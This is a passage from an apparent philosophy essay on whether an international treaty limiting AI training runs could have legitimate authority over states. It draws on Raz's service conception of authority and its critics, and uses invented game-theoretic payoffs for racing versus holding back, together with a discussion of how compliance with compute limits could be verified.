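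The leading state in AI might similarly argue that its laboratories are the most careful in the world, so the limit on training runs should apply only to other states. Even if its laboratories are the most careful, it would still be deciding alone how much danger all other peoples have to live with, and Tasioulas's argument gives it a reason not to do so. It is unclear how strong this reason is. The leading state could show others some respect by consulting them and publishing its safety tests, without accepting a binding limit. Tasioulas also does not deny that authority can in general vary from one state to another.

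### A government's goals and its people's reasons

A reason, as Raz uses the word, is different from a goal. In a draft on explanatory and normative reasons, he describes a normative reason as a fact that gives an action a point or purpose. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, he discusses the thought that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal.

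Krehoff (2011), in *The Legitimacy of International Legal Institutions*, illustrates the same distinction with a woman who wants a gin and tonic and unknowingly makes it with poison that looks and smells like gin. Her desire and her sensible but false belief explain why she drinks it, but she still has a reason not to. Krehoff takes Raz's theory to concern objective reasons of this kind, which can conflict with a person's desires as well as with false beliefs. In Krehoff's other example, a man finds a wallet full of money and decides to spend it on a holiday in the Swiss Alps. His motive is intelligible, but he ought to return the wallet.

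Suppose the follower's president wants the larger training run because the resulting model would help the secret police identify opponents. The agency's limit would frustrate this goal, but the follower's people have no reason to want the president's critics in jail, and they have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe. If the limit helps the state act on those reasons, it passes the normal justification thesis, whatever the president thinks of it. Scherz makes a similar point about undemocratic states in general, arguing that a people still has its reasons even when it can't act on them.

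Elections and coups change governments' goals much faster than they change what a population has reason to do. Hadjigeorgiou (2016), in *Legitimacy, Authority, Reasons, and International Norms*, argues that the legitimacy of international norms can't rest on the reasons of whichever government is in power, because later governments and generations inherit the norms. Officials should accept or reject a norm based on reasons that apply to real people. On this view, a new president's dislike of an AI treaty doesn't change the reasons that supported it.

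Besson's account complicates the case of the self-serving president. Besson holds that international law can bind a state as legitimate law only when the state represents its people. Otherwise, the law has no such authority over the state or its people, though any duty to do what is morally correct remains. In that case, the president would still do wrong by endangering millions of foreigners, but the agency's vote to halve the limit would not make the act any more wrong. If representation requires competitive elections, a treaty joined by the United States and China might have authority over the United States but not over China.

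Scherz avoids this result by presuming that states speak for their peoples, even when their institutions fall short of democratic ideals, and by holding that an institution has the same authority over democratic and undemocratic members. This seems the better view for a limit on AI. Besson's restriction rightly aims to protect people from burdens that nobody accepted on their behalf. But foreigners have a claim not to be exposed to lethal risk, and that claim seems no weaker when the government exposing them also mistreats its own citizens.

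### Can outsiders tell a state what its reasons are?

Many governments will dislike the idea that they have reasons they don't recognise. Suppose the follower is a fairly poor country with a colonial past, and experts from richer countries dominate the agency. The agency tells the follower that its people have more reason to fear a catastrophe than to want faster growth. The follower's parliament disagrees, and it could point out that colonial officials also claimed to know what was good for the people they ruled.

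Under Raz's theory, though, the agency can be wrong about what reasons the follower's people have. If it is, its directives may fail the normal justification thesis, and then they don't bind. The follower can therefore use the theory to object, just as the agency can use it to justify itself. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help much when both sides are sincere and neither can prove its case. Scherz complains that pointing to objective reasons gives little guidance where people reasonably disagree about values.

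A deeper version of the complaint denies that such reasons exist. In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the act must serve something the person already cares about, or would care about after thinking clearly. On the external reading, the claim can be true whatever the person cares about. Williams doubted that there were any external reasons. If he was right, the self-serving president still has a reason to avoid a disaster at home, since it might end his rule, but perhaps no reason to worry about deaths abroad. But most people care at least somewhat about not killing strangers, so if Besson is right to look behind the state to its citizens, even the internal reading probably gives the follower some of the reasons the treaty needs.

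Krehoff suggests limiting what outsiders may decide by separating the choice of overall goals from the technical work of achieving them. An authority can fairly easily be legitimate on technical matters, because some people know more about them than others. Authority over goals would require moral experts whom others could identify, and Krehoff thinks that people may decide their goals for themselves in all but exceptional circumstances. Under this division, the agency could tell the follower how likely a run of a given size is to go wrong and what safeguards would help, but not how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk.

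When the agency halves a numerical limit, it relies on both an estimate of the danger and a judgement about how much danger is worth accepting. The follower's complaint is therefore strong when the agency is trading the follower's prosperity against the follower's own safety. It is much weaker when the danger falls on other countries, just as a family whose garden fills with smoke from a factory next door isn't meddling when it tells the owner that there is a reason to fit a filter.

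### The reasons for and against limiting AI

None of these writers applies the theory to dangerous AI, and Scherz gives peace and climate change as examples of problems that states can't handle well alone. Applied to the example treaty, their arguments suggest three reasons that a limit on training runs could serve.

A state has a reason to protect its own people from dying in an AI catastrophe. Hardly any government would deny this, and it holds on every account of the state. A state also has a reason not to impose a risk of death on people in other countries, who usually have no say in its AI policy. Tasioulas's point adds to this reason, since a catastrophe could destroy other peoples' institutions as well as kill people.

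The third reason, which is more disputed, concerns people who do not yet exist. A disaster that left the world's survivors much poorer would harm future people who would be born anyway, and many people accept a duty to avoid that. Human extinction would instead prevent future people from existing. Some philosophers consider this by far the worst thing about extinction, while others deny that anyone can be wronged by never being born. The case for the treaty doesn't depend on who is right, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to prevent it.

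States also have serious reasons to keep developing AI. It might help a state defend itself, and a state that followed the treaty could leave its people exposed if a holdout did not. Economic growth pays for schools and pensions, and in a poor country it can save lives. More capable models might also speed up medical research, in which case each cancelled training run would harm people too, though no one could identify them.

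Whether the follower should go ahead with its planned run can depend on whose lives it counts, as an invented example shows. Suppose the follower has 80 million people, about one per cent of the world's population, and the run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that would kill a tenth of the people in every country. The expected toll is 80 deaths in the follower and about 8,000 worldwide. Suppose also that the run would lead to drugs that save 1,000 of the follower's citizens and nobody abroad. The follower should go ahead if it counts only its own people but cancel if it counts everyone, because 1,000 is more than 80 and less than 8,000.

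But if the drugs reached every country and worked equally well there, they would save about 100,000 people, and the total would again favour the run. Concern for foreigners therefore doesn't automatically support a lower limit. It supports one most clearly when a state keeps the benefits for itself and imposes the risk on other countries.

Adding up lives also leaves out how the deaths come about. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others, and a state may likewise be wrong to risk foreigners' lives to produce medicines, even if the expected result is good. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to tiny risks, since ordinary flights also impose a tiny risk on the people below.

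Under the dependence thesis, the agency's directives should rest on the reasons that apply to the states subject to it. These include defence, growth and medicine as well as the danger of catastrophe. The agency has to look for the right balance among them, just as an arbitrator between neighbours has to listen to both. It should give no weight to some of a government's aims, such as a president's wish to find and jail his critics.

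### If a state's own advantage can't ground a duty

Scherz thinks that some of these reasons can't support authority, however strong they are. Scherz starts with a case from the philosopher Leslie Green. Carol is an excellent investment counsellor, and David is certain to do best if he follows her advice. His managing his own money also has no intrinsic value. Even so, Carol has no authority over David's finances. Her skill shows that he would be justified in giving her authority, and that she would be justified in having it if he did.

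Scherz imagines someone stranded alone on a desert island, with no hope of rescue, so that their choices affect no one else. Loudspeakers issue commands based on good information about the island and the castaway's goals. Ignoring the commands might be foolish, but it wouldn't be morally wrong. Scherz concludes that when only the agent's own interests are at stake, good guidance can't create authority without some further authorisation, such as consent. Raz's independence condition might exempt the castaway, but Scherz objects that it doesn't say which matters people should decide for themselves.

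The island case is convincing, but one of Raz's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. People's reasons not to take harmful drugs mostly concern their own good, yet a drug regulator seems to have authority over them. Scherz could answer that drug laws mainly restrain sellers, who might harm others, and that a lone user who ignores a warning wrongs nobody. This is plausible, but it won't settle the matter for people who think the user has a duty to obey. Scherz also notes that Raz rejects the division between prudential and moral reasons because he thinks all reasons rest on values. This doesn't refute the argument, which depends on who is affected and could be made without the word "moral".

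Advocates of an AI treaty often tell a government that its own country would be safer inside the treaty. If Scherz is right, this argument loses some of its force. If we see the state as a people with its own will, the country's safety is a self-regarding reason and gives only prudential support to the treaty. It could still support the treaty's authority if we see the state as an institution, because citizens are then others whom the government has to protect.

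The risk to foreigners is a reason for the treaty on all three views. Scherz treats securing peace and addressing climate change as morally mandatory purposes, and trade and investment as permissible ones. Preventing an AI catastrophe that crosses borders is clearly also a mandatory purpose.

The philosopher John Simmons's objection to political authority helps to show why. He argues that people who mind their own moral business have no duty to buy an insurance company's policies, however good the company is, and that a just state has no better claim on them. Scherz replies that people who live near each other can't just mind their own business, because what each of them does constantly threatens to interfere with the others. A country with no large data centres might fairly say that it is minding its own business, but neither the follower nor the holdout can say so once its laboratory starts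 a run that could kill people on another continent. Whether a treaty can bind a state that never joined is a further dispute.

Even so, Scherz grants that defeating a state's claim to be left alone doesn't prove that a particular institution has authority over it. The agency would still have to help states act on their duty to foreigners, and its authority would extend only as far as that duty. Suppose it also told the follower to keep AI tutors out of primary schools because children would learn more without them. The agency might be right, but the follower's choice would put nobody abroad at risk, so on the picture of the state as a people, the follower could treat the instruction as advice.

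## How could a treaty make states better at avoiding an AI catastrophe?

A state can have strong reasons to avoid an AI catastrophe and still act on them badly. Its experts may underestimate the danger of a training run. Or they may judge the danger correctly, but the government goes ahead because it expects a rival to do the same. According to Raz, a political authority can address the first kind of failure by judging better than its subjects would by themselves, and the second by coordinating what they do.

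### One limit for everyone

Raz thinks the two services are usually mixed, and a limit on training runs is a good example. One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

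The drafters admit that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce something dangerous. They set the limit slightly below the size of the runs developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms. An agency with good technical staff should judge this risk better than most governments would. But the evidence would presumably support half that limit, or twice it, about as well, and a state whose rival kept to a higher limit would probably not hold back for long. The agency therefore also has to get every state to use the same limit, and it judges the risk and sets the common limit in a single vote.

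### Would a convention be enough?

Some philosophers doubt that coordination needs an authority. Drivers can keep to one side of the road without a law, just because other drivers do, a pattern philosophers call a convention. States have something similar. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have never signed a treaty banning their use.

Raz replies that most coordination is unlike driving, because it requires different people to do different things. This is true of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. To keep new chips out of secret data centres, Taiwan would have to track what leaves TSMC's factories, the Netherlands would have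 to control ASML's exports, and the United States and China would have to open their data centres to inspectors. It is hard to see how states would take on these different tasks out of habit, so somebody has to assign them.

People also disagree about whether they need to coordinate. Drivers all want to avoid collisions, so a convention can develop among them. Governments have no such agreement about AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. Raz argues that an authority can also decide when coordination is needed.

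His reply works better for an existing agency than for the creation of one. When citizens disagree about whether a new problem needs a common rule, a legislature can usually decide. States have no such legislature for AI, and a government that doubts the danger will probably also doubt the need for an agency. But once thirty states have joined the example treaty, the agency can settle their continuing disagreements about how strict the limit should be.

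It would have to do so often. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would after three years produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many at the start. A convention might hold a fixed number in place for decades, but the number would become more permissive every year. (The draft also restricts research on algorithms, partly for this reason.)

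Somebody also has to decide when the danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. The organisation would have to use its judgement, and every party would have to accept its decision at the same time, because a state that resumed early would restart the race.

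### Racing and holding back

A small model shows when coordination matters most. Its numbers are invented.

Two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 6% if only one does, and 1% if neither does. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 4, and a state that holds back alone loses 5. If both make the same choice, neither gains or loses any advantage. Each state loses L in a catastrophe. A state's payoff is its advantage minus the chance of catastrophe multiplied by L, so with L = 20 a state that races alone gets 4 − 0.06 × 20 = 2.8.

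The value of L depends on whose losses the state counts. Suppose L is 20 when the state counts only its own citizens' losses. The table gives a state's payoff for each of its choices, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| L = 20 | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | −0.2 | −6.2 |
| **Race** | 2.8 | −2.0 |

The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −2. If both had held back, each would have got −0.2.

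Now suppose that each state also counts the people who would die abroad, which raises L to 100.

| L = 100 | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | −1 | −11 |
| **Race** | −2 | −10 |

Racing is no longer always better. A state does better to hold back if the other holds back (−1 rather than −2), and to race if the other races (−10 rather than −11). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each state is willing to hold back as long as it is assured that the other will.

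At L = 150, perhaps because the states also care about future generations, the answer changes again.

| L = 150 | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | −1.5 | −14 |
| **Race** | −5 | −15 |

Each state should now hold back, whatever the other does. If the other races, racing too would avoid the loss of 5, but it would raise the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, which is an expected loss of 6.

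If the other state holds back, holding back is better when −0.01L is greater than 4 − 0.06L, that is, when L is above 80. If the other state races, holding back is better when −5 − 0.06L is greater than −0.10L, that is, when L is above 125. So a state should always race when L is below 80, match the other state when L is between 80 and 125, and always hold back when L is above 125.

### Where coordination helps most

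When L is between 80 and 125, a treaty can change what a state ought to do without threats or payments, by changing what it can expect of its rival. At L = 100, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. That threshold is about 74% at L = 90 and about 9% at L = 120. Suppose that at L = 100, without a treaty, each state thinks the other is 30% likely to hold back. Both race, and each gets −10. If a treaty with a clear limit and regular inspections raises each state's estimate to 90%, both should hold back, and each gets −1.

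At L = 20, assurance alone achieves nothing, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 3 by racing. The treaty would need an expected penalty of more than 3 for a breach. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the actual penalty would have to be more than 6. Such a treaty could still make both states safer, but their reason to comply would come from the penalty.

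When L is above 125, states don't need a treaty to know whether to hold back. This is awkward for advocates who say that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because the more convincing their case, the less a government can excuse its own racing by pointing to the lack of a treaty. Even so, a state at L = 150 gets −14 if it holds back alone and −1.5 if its rival does too, so it still has a lot to gain from getting its rival to hold back. An agency might also help a government that ought to hold back but fails to, because it underestimates the danger or gives in to its laboratories. The agency would help through better judgement or a steadier will, which also count in Raz's account.

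Researchers disagree about which of these games real states are playing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the choice between pausing and racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the game at L = 100. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), as in the model here, the answer depends on how much each state thinks a catastrophe would cost. The paper also describes a world in which the frontrunner fears a catastrophe enough to pause. In the model here, if the leading state has L = 150 and the follower has L = 20, the leader should hold back and the follower should race. A treaty would then have to change the follower's payoffs, because assuring the follower that the leader will hold back would only confirm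 that it could race alone.

The middle range is also fairly sensitive to the model's assumptions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If this raised the chance of catastrophe when both states race from 10% to 12%, and changed nothing else, the upper cut-off would fall from 125 to about 83, and the range in which assurance is decisive would almost disappear. In the model, a state can also care about foreign deaths while ignoring its rival's strategic losses. If L were above 25, a state that counted its rival's gains and losses equally with its own should hold back whatever the rival did. Coordination therefore matters most to states that care about foreigners but still favour themselves, as many governments probably do.

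Finally, the model assumes that the danger nearly disappears if both states hold back, but a real pause might only postpone it. In Gan's scenario, the global chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% if they first pause together for 24 months while continuing safety research. The 7% figure assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced AI in the scenario ends the danger from the other country's AI by doing so. If both programmes run to completion after the pause, the chance is 79%. A treaty that stops the race for two years and then lets it resume unchanged may therefore do very little good.

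### A treaty that the leading states ignore

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most political philosophers treat legitimate authority as the more basic idea and use it to explain de facto authority. Raz still holds that people must actually follow a political authority before it can be legitimate, because much of what political authorities do for people depends on general obedience. A doctor can help one patient who listens even if most others don't, but obeying a traffic code can be fatal when most drivers ignore it.

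Suppose the example treaty is in force and the leading state disregards the limit. At L = 100, the follower gets −11 by holding back and −10 by racing. Obeying the agency would make the follower worse at acting on its own reasons, so the limit fails the normal justification thesis for that state, however wise the agency is. At L = 150, the follower ought to hold back, but it ought to do so even if the agency did not exist.

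Twenty-eight obedient members would not fix this if none of them could train a dangerous model. The states that must obey are those whose conduct the service depends on, and they differ from one provision to another. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands followed the agency's rules on tracking chips, those rules might do some good even if the leading state ignored the limit on training runs. Because authority is piecemeal, the agency could have authority over chip exports without having it over training.

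This requirement is less lenient to powerful states than it seems, because it frees them only from the duty that the agency's directive would have added. By ignoring the limit, the leading state helps to destroy the agency's authority, and it can then correctly say that the agency has none. But if the follower was ready to hold back, the leading state at L = 100 still had sufficient reason to do the same. It acted wrongly by racing, and it can't use the collapse of a scheme it wrecked as an excuse.

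A related difficulty is that a new treaty can't have this kind of authority until states follow it, and they may want to see it working first. A duty to obey the agency therefore can't explain why the first states should begin. One remedy is to delay every state's obligations until all the important states have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. This means no state has to restrain itself alone, but any of the 44 can block the treaty, which is still not in force.

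### Better than what?

Whether a state does better by following the agency, as Raz's test requires, can depend on what other states do. At L = 20, a state gets −0.2 if everyone follows the treaty and −2 if there is no treaty and everyone races, so the treaty seems to benefit it. But if the others follow the treaty anyway, the state gets 2.8 by racing, so it seems to do worse by following the treaty.

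Raz applies his test to one subject at a time, so the second comparison, with racing alone, fits it better. A treaty can therefore be good for all its members together without having authority over any of them, at least if they have only self-regarding reasons. At L = 100 both comparisons favour the treaty, because the treaty's −1 is better than both the −10 of a general race and the −2 of racing alone. This is another reason the case for the treaty is strongest when states count foreign lives.

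A harder question is whether the treaty has to be better than other possible treaties. Suppose the leading state drafts it to suit itself, with rules on chips and inspections that impose an extra burden of 6 on the follower. At L = 100 the follower then gets −7, which is still better than the −10 of a general race. If the test compared the treaty only with having no treaty, the leading state could keep nearly all the benefit of cooperation and still claim authority over the follower. A comparison with the follower racing alone is stricter. If the follower can escape the extra burden by racing, any burden above 1 gives it more reason to race than to comply. Fairness therefore has some weight even though the theory never mentions it, because an unfair treaty gives the disadvantaged state less reason to comply.

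Comparing the treaty with an ideal one would set the standard too high. Every agency could be a little wiser or fairer, so none would have authority, and each state would be free to race while it waited for a better treaty. Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane have proposed a standard between these extremes for global institutions. They hold that an institution's legitimacy comes into doubt when a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits and the transition to it would not be too burdensome. For AI, the burden of the transition matters most. If the parties could amend the follower's terms next year while keeping the limit in place, the agency would have a weak claim to impose the old terms for longer. If they would have to dissolve the treaty first and race in the meantime, the follower would usually do better to comply and press for reform.

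### What the draft treaties would do

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues specifies in much more detail who would decide what.

The treaty's technical body would set safeguards, keep a list of permitted training methods, and review the code and data for every run above the monitoring threshold. If a model showed worrying abilities during training, the body could order the developer's country to pause the run. That order would be a directive in the full sense and would combine both services, because the technical staff would judge the danger and all parties would have to accept their judgement.

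An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would sit above the technical body. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The body's director could change the limit on training runs at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The vetoes would leave the body with little authority over either country, though the drafters defend the arrangement as a reflection of geopolitical reality.

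Finke discusses how an expert council could decide whether the danger has fallen enough to relax a limit. The parties could ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. But governments might weigh extinction against unemployment differently from the experts, or want to be more or less cautious, and might then see the council as a threat to their sovereignty. Finke's alternative is to ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of safety problems that the parties agreed on beforehand. Like Krehoff's division between technical work and overall goals, this would leave governments to choose how much risk to accept.

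Many proposals would give an authority less power than these. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven provide for on-site inspectors, but only four would have an authority approve training runs in advance. Without telling any state what to do, inspectors can assure each one that its rivals are holding back. In the model's middle range, that assurance might be most of what states need.

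### Checking on rivals

A state that cannot see what its rival is doing has little reason for confidence, so the coordination service depends heavily on verification. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their claim is more plausible for some tasks than for others.

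Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect monitoring to be enough at known sites, because inspectors could shut down a whole site as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible while so few firms make them. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It has located the buildings for only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

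The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Satellites can't reliably detect clusters that small, so the draft also relies on sales records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, still far fewer than satellites reliably detect, could therefore reach the prohibited 10²⁴ in about eleven days.

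Researchers are working on parts of the problem of verifying compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world, so that inspectors would have evidence of how the owner used the chips. The method does not require a processor that both sides trust. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check that laboratories aren't doing forbidden research, from reviews of training code to search warrants, and warns that some aren't ready to use and others may prove undesirable. None of these methods would locate an undeclared data centre.

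However, even fairly weak monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it that have agreed to pause. Complying is worth 2.5 to the follower, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and being caught is worth 1.0, because the leader then resumes the race. If the leader has a 32% chance of catching the follower in time, cheating is also worth 2.5 on average. Monitoring this weak gives much less protection against the danger itself, since a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

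The monitoring also has to improve as the pause goes on. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret project could catch up with the paused leader faster each year. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. This leaves the leader less time to discover the project and respond. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. These figures assume certain payoffs and that even a temporary lead would be decisive. In the same example, a leader that failed to notice the project for three years would still reach the most advanced level first.

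*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, has the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. According to Gan's figures, halving the cost of monitoring would sustain an agreement for just under 32 months, little more than half the length of that pause.

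## Does that help create a duty to obey, or only a good reason to comply?

If a treaty makes states better at avoiding a catastrophe, they have a good reason to follow it. Many of Raz's critics accept this but deny that anything more follows, because people can have excellent reasons to follow someone who has no right to give them orders. If the critics are right, the agency in the example treaty may give wise advice and coordinate states usefully, but no state has a duty to obey it.

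### One secret run

Suppose the agency has halved the limit on training runs, and the leading state's best laboratory asks its government for permission to exceed the new limit once, in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. The engineers are sure that the run would be safe, and the government's experts agree. The model would earn a lot of money, and nobody could tell from using it how large the run had been.

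Even a government that cares about foreigners might see no reason to hold back. In the earlier model of racing, a state that counts deaths abroad (L = 100) gets −1 when both states hold back, because a 1% chance of catastrophe remains. If the leading state believes that its run would not add to that risk, it expects 4 − 1 = 3 from going ahead.

On purely prudential grounds, the government only has to weigh the gain from the run against the expected loss from discovery. If the run is worth 4 whether or not anyone finds out, and discovery would mean a loss of 16, it should go ahead when the chance of discovery is below 25%. This treats the penalty as a price for disobeying, a view lawyers usually reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) cites a 1984 English judgment which held that nobody can buy the right to disobey the law by paying a penalty.

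The leading state has also promised to accept the agency's limits, and exceeding them would break that promise even if nobody found out. But the other parties could release it from the promise, and its government might think an enormous gain justifies breaking a promise when nobody gets hurt.

If the agency has authority in Raz's sense, its directive pre-empts the considerations the agency was supposed to weigh, including how profitable and how safe large runs are. The government then may not act on its own judgment, however certain it becomes. Pre-emption matters most in cases like this, where a government that weighed everything itself would go ahead.

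Even the state with the best engineers should set aside their certainty that a run is safe, because other governments will sometimes feel just as sure. Suppose governments this confident are right 95% of the time and start ten such runs in total. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one run is dangerous is about 40%. Each government sees only its own run, but an agency can consider all ten when it sets a limit.

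This gives the leading state a strong reason to distrust its own certainty. It doesn't yet show that the state owes anyone obedience.

### Experts who can't give orders

Leslie Green's investment counsellor, Carol, has no authority over David's money, however good her advice is. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes a similar example from Stephen Darwall, who supposes that he would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. The normal justification thesis seems to give the expert authority over him. Yet if he ignored her, he would only be foolish, and she would have no right to complain.

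Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind". The benefits of treating someone as an authority are a reason to treat her as one, but they don't make her one. Similarly, a large bribe might give someone a reason to try to believe that the earth is flat, but it isn't evidence for that belief.

In Darwall's view, authority includes the standing to hold people accountable. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his main book on the subject, *The Second-Person Standpoint*, describes a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. A private who refuses makes a mistake and also, in some sense, wrongs the sergeant. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) discusses Darwall's contrasting example of an alarm clock whose recorded voice orders its owner out of bed. The owner might do well to treat the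 recording as an order but isn't answerable to the clock. An AI treaty might similarly use software that sounds an alarm when a training run reaches the limit. A government might be wise never to override the alarm, but it couldn't owe the software an explanation for doing so.

In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) replied that the financial expert indeed has no practical authority, but denied that she meets the normal justification thesis. Darwall ought to accept her expert opinion about which fund is best. Once he does, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, so taking her orders would not improve his choice. Raz concluded that an instruction fails the thesis when the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what would be good to do anyway.

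McBride finds two principles behind this reply, without judging whether it succeeds. The first is that an expert's instruction fails the thesis if, once she has given it, the other person knows as much about the matter as she does. The second is that people must be able to know that the expert knows better, since otherwise they could not learn anything from her say-so. Together, the principles imply that an expert whom everyone can recognise as an expert loses her advantage on each question as soon as she answers it.

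This defence takes away much of the authority that the agency seemed to have. Suppose its scientists find that runs above a certain size have a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster, and the leading state can tell that the scientists are reliable. The state should then believe them, even if they must keep some of their evidence secret, and it needs no order. The agency's better judgement would therefore support only its advice. Its authority would have to come from instructions that coordinate what people do or fix boundaries that would otherwise be indeterminate, both of which Raz contrasts with expert opinion. When the agency picks one figure from a range of reasonable limits, no expert could have known that figure before the vote.

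Raz's reply also leaves out people who know what they should do but don't do it. A government might accept the scientists' report in full and still approve the run because an election is near. Following orders would then improve its conduct even though it already knew what to do, and Raz himself lists a steadier will among the justifications for authority. But Darwall can adapt his example to this case. Someone who knows exactly which fund is best but can't bring himself to save would do better under the expert's orders, and the expert would still have no right to his obedience.

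A better answer for the example treaty is that both cases concern a person's own money. According to Star and Delmas, Darwall argues that Raz's thesis is plausible only when the background reasons already involve being accountable to someone. If David were a trustee who invested teachers' pensions, the teachers could demand that he take competent advice, and he would wrong them if he gambled their savings on a hunch. The leading state is in a similar position, because people abroad can demand that it not expose them to a serious risk of death.

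The objection therefore doesn't show that the leading state is accountable to nobody. It still counts against the agency, because the teachers' claim on David doesn't give Carol a right to give him orders.

### An authority that is always right

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, raises an objection that remains even when people have duties to others. He imagines an authority with perfect moral judgement that always commands exactly what morality requires. People would have a duty to do everything it commanded, but only because they already had a duty to do each of those things. If perfect judgement can't create a duty to obey, neither can the judgement of an agency that is merely better than most governments.

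If the secret run is too dangerous, then even before anybody voted, the leading state had a duty not to start it. That duty matters most to the people at risk. Himma's argument doesn't weaken it, but suggests that the agency added nothing to it.

Raz can reply that authorities also settle matters that morality leaves open, such as which side of the road to drive on. Himma agrees that traffic laws change what people have reason to do. He also thinks that driving on the wrong side is seriously wrong, but only because it endangers people who are keeping to the correct side. In his view, it matters who made the rule only because others will follow rules from that source.

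The driver creates a danger by failing to do what others do. The secret run is different, because other states' restraint would not make it more dangerous. If the run is safe, it does not endanger anyone who relied on the limit. The leading state's conduct is closer to cheating, since the other parties have cancelled runs of their own and it profits from their restraint.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a principle of fairness that fits this complaint. Under this principle, when people restrict their freedom under the shared rules of a reasonably just joint effort, anyone who benefits has a duty to contribute a fair share. That would give the leading state a duty to the other parties even if the run were perfectly safe. But a fair share might differ from what the agency orders. If the agency made the leading state give up far more than its rivals, fairness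 alone would not require the state to comply in full.

A duty to others can also need an authority because it is too vague to act on. States have a duty not to impose excessive risks on foreigners, but moral reflection cannot turn that duty into a specific limit on the number of calculations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers similarly hold that a state partly determines what its citizens owe each other as a matter of justice, by defining property, contracts and crimes. An agency that sets a limit would also make a vague duty definite. No figure is correct before the agency sets one, so even an infallible authority could not have discovered it.

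This seems to be the best reply to Himma, though it covers only a range of cases. The agency's vote creates a duty when some reasonable limits would forbid a run and others would allow it, because the vote then determines whether the run counts as too risky. If every reasonable limit would forbid the run, the duty not to start it already exists before the vote. A vote to forbid a run that every reasonable limit would allow doesn't make an existing duty more precise, so it doesn't make the run wrong in that way.

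The leading state might offer to do its duty differently, by spending all the profits from the run on safety research. John Simmons raises a similar difficulty for governments. Amnesty International can't demand dues from people who never joined, however much good the money would do, because they may support justice in other ways. The leading state did join the treaty, but its offer would be inadequate even if it hadn't. Safety research can't replace a limit that works only if every capable state observes it, and the people at risk haven't agreed to the exchange.

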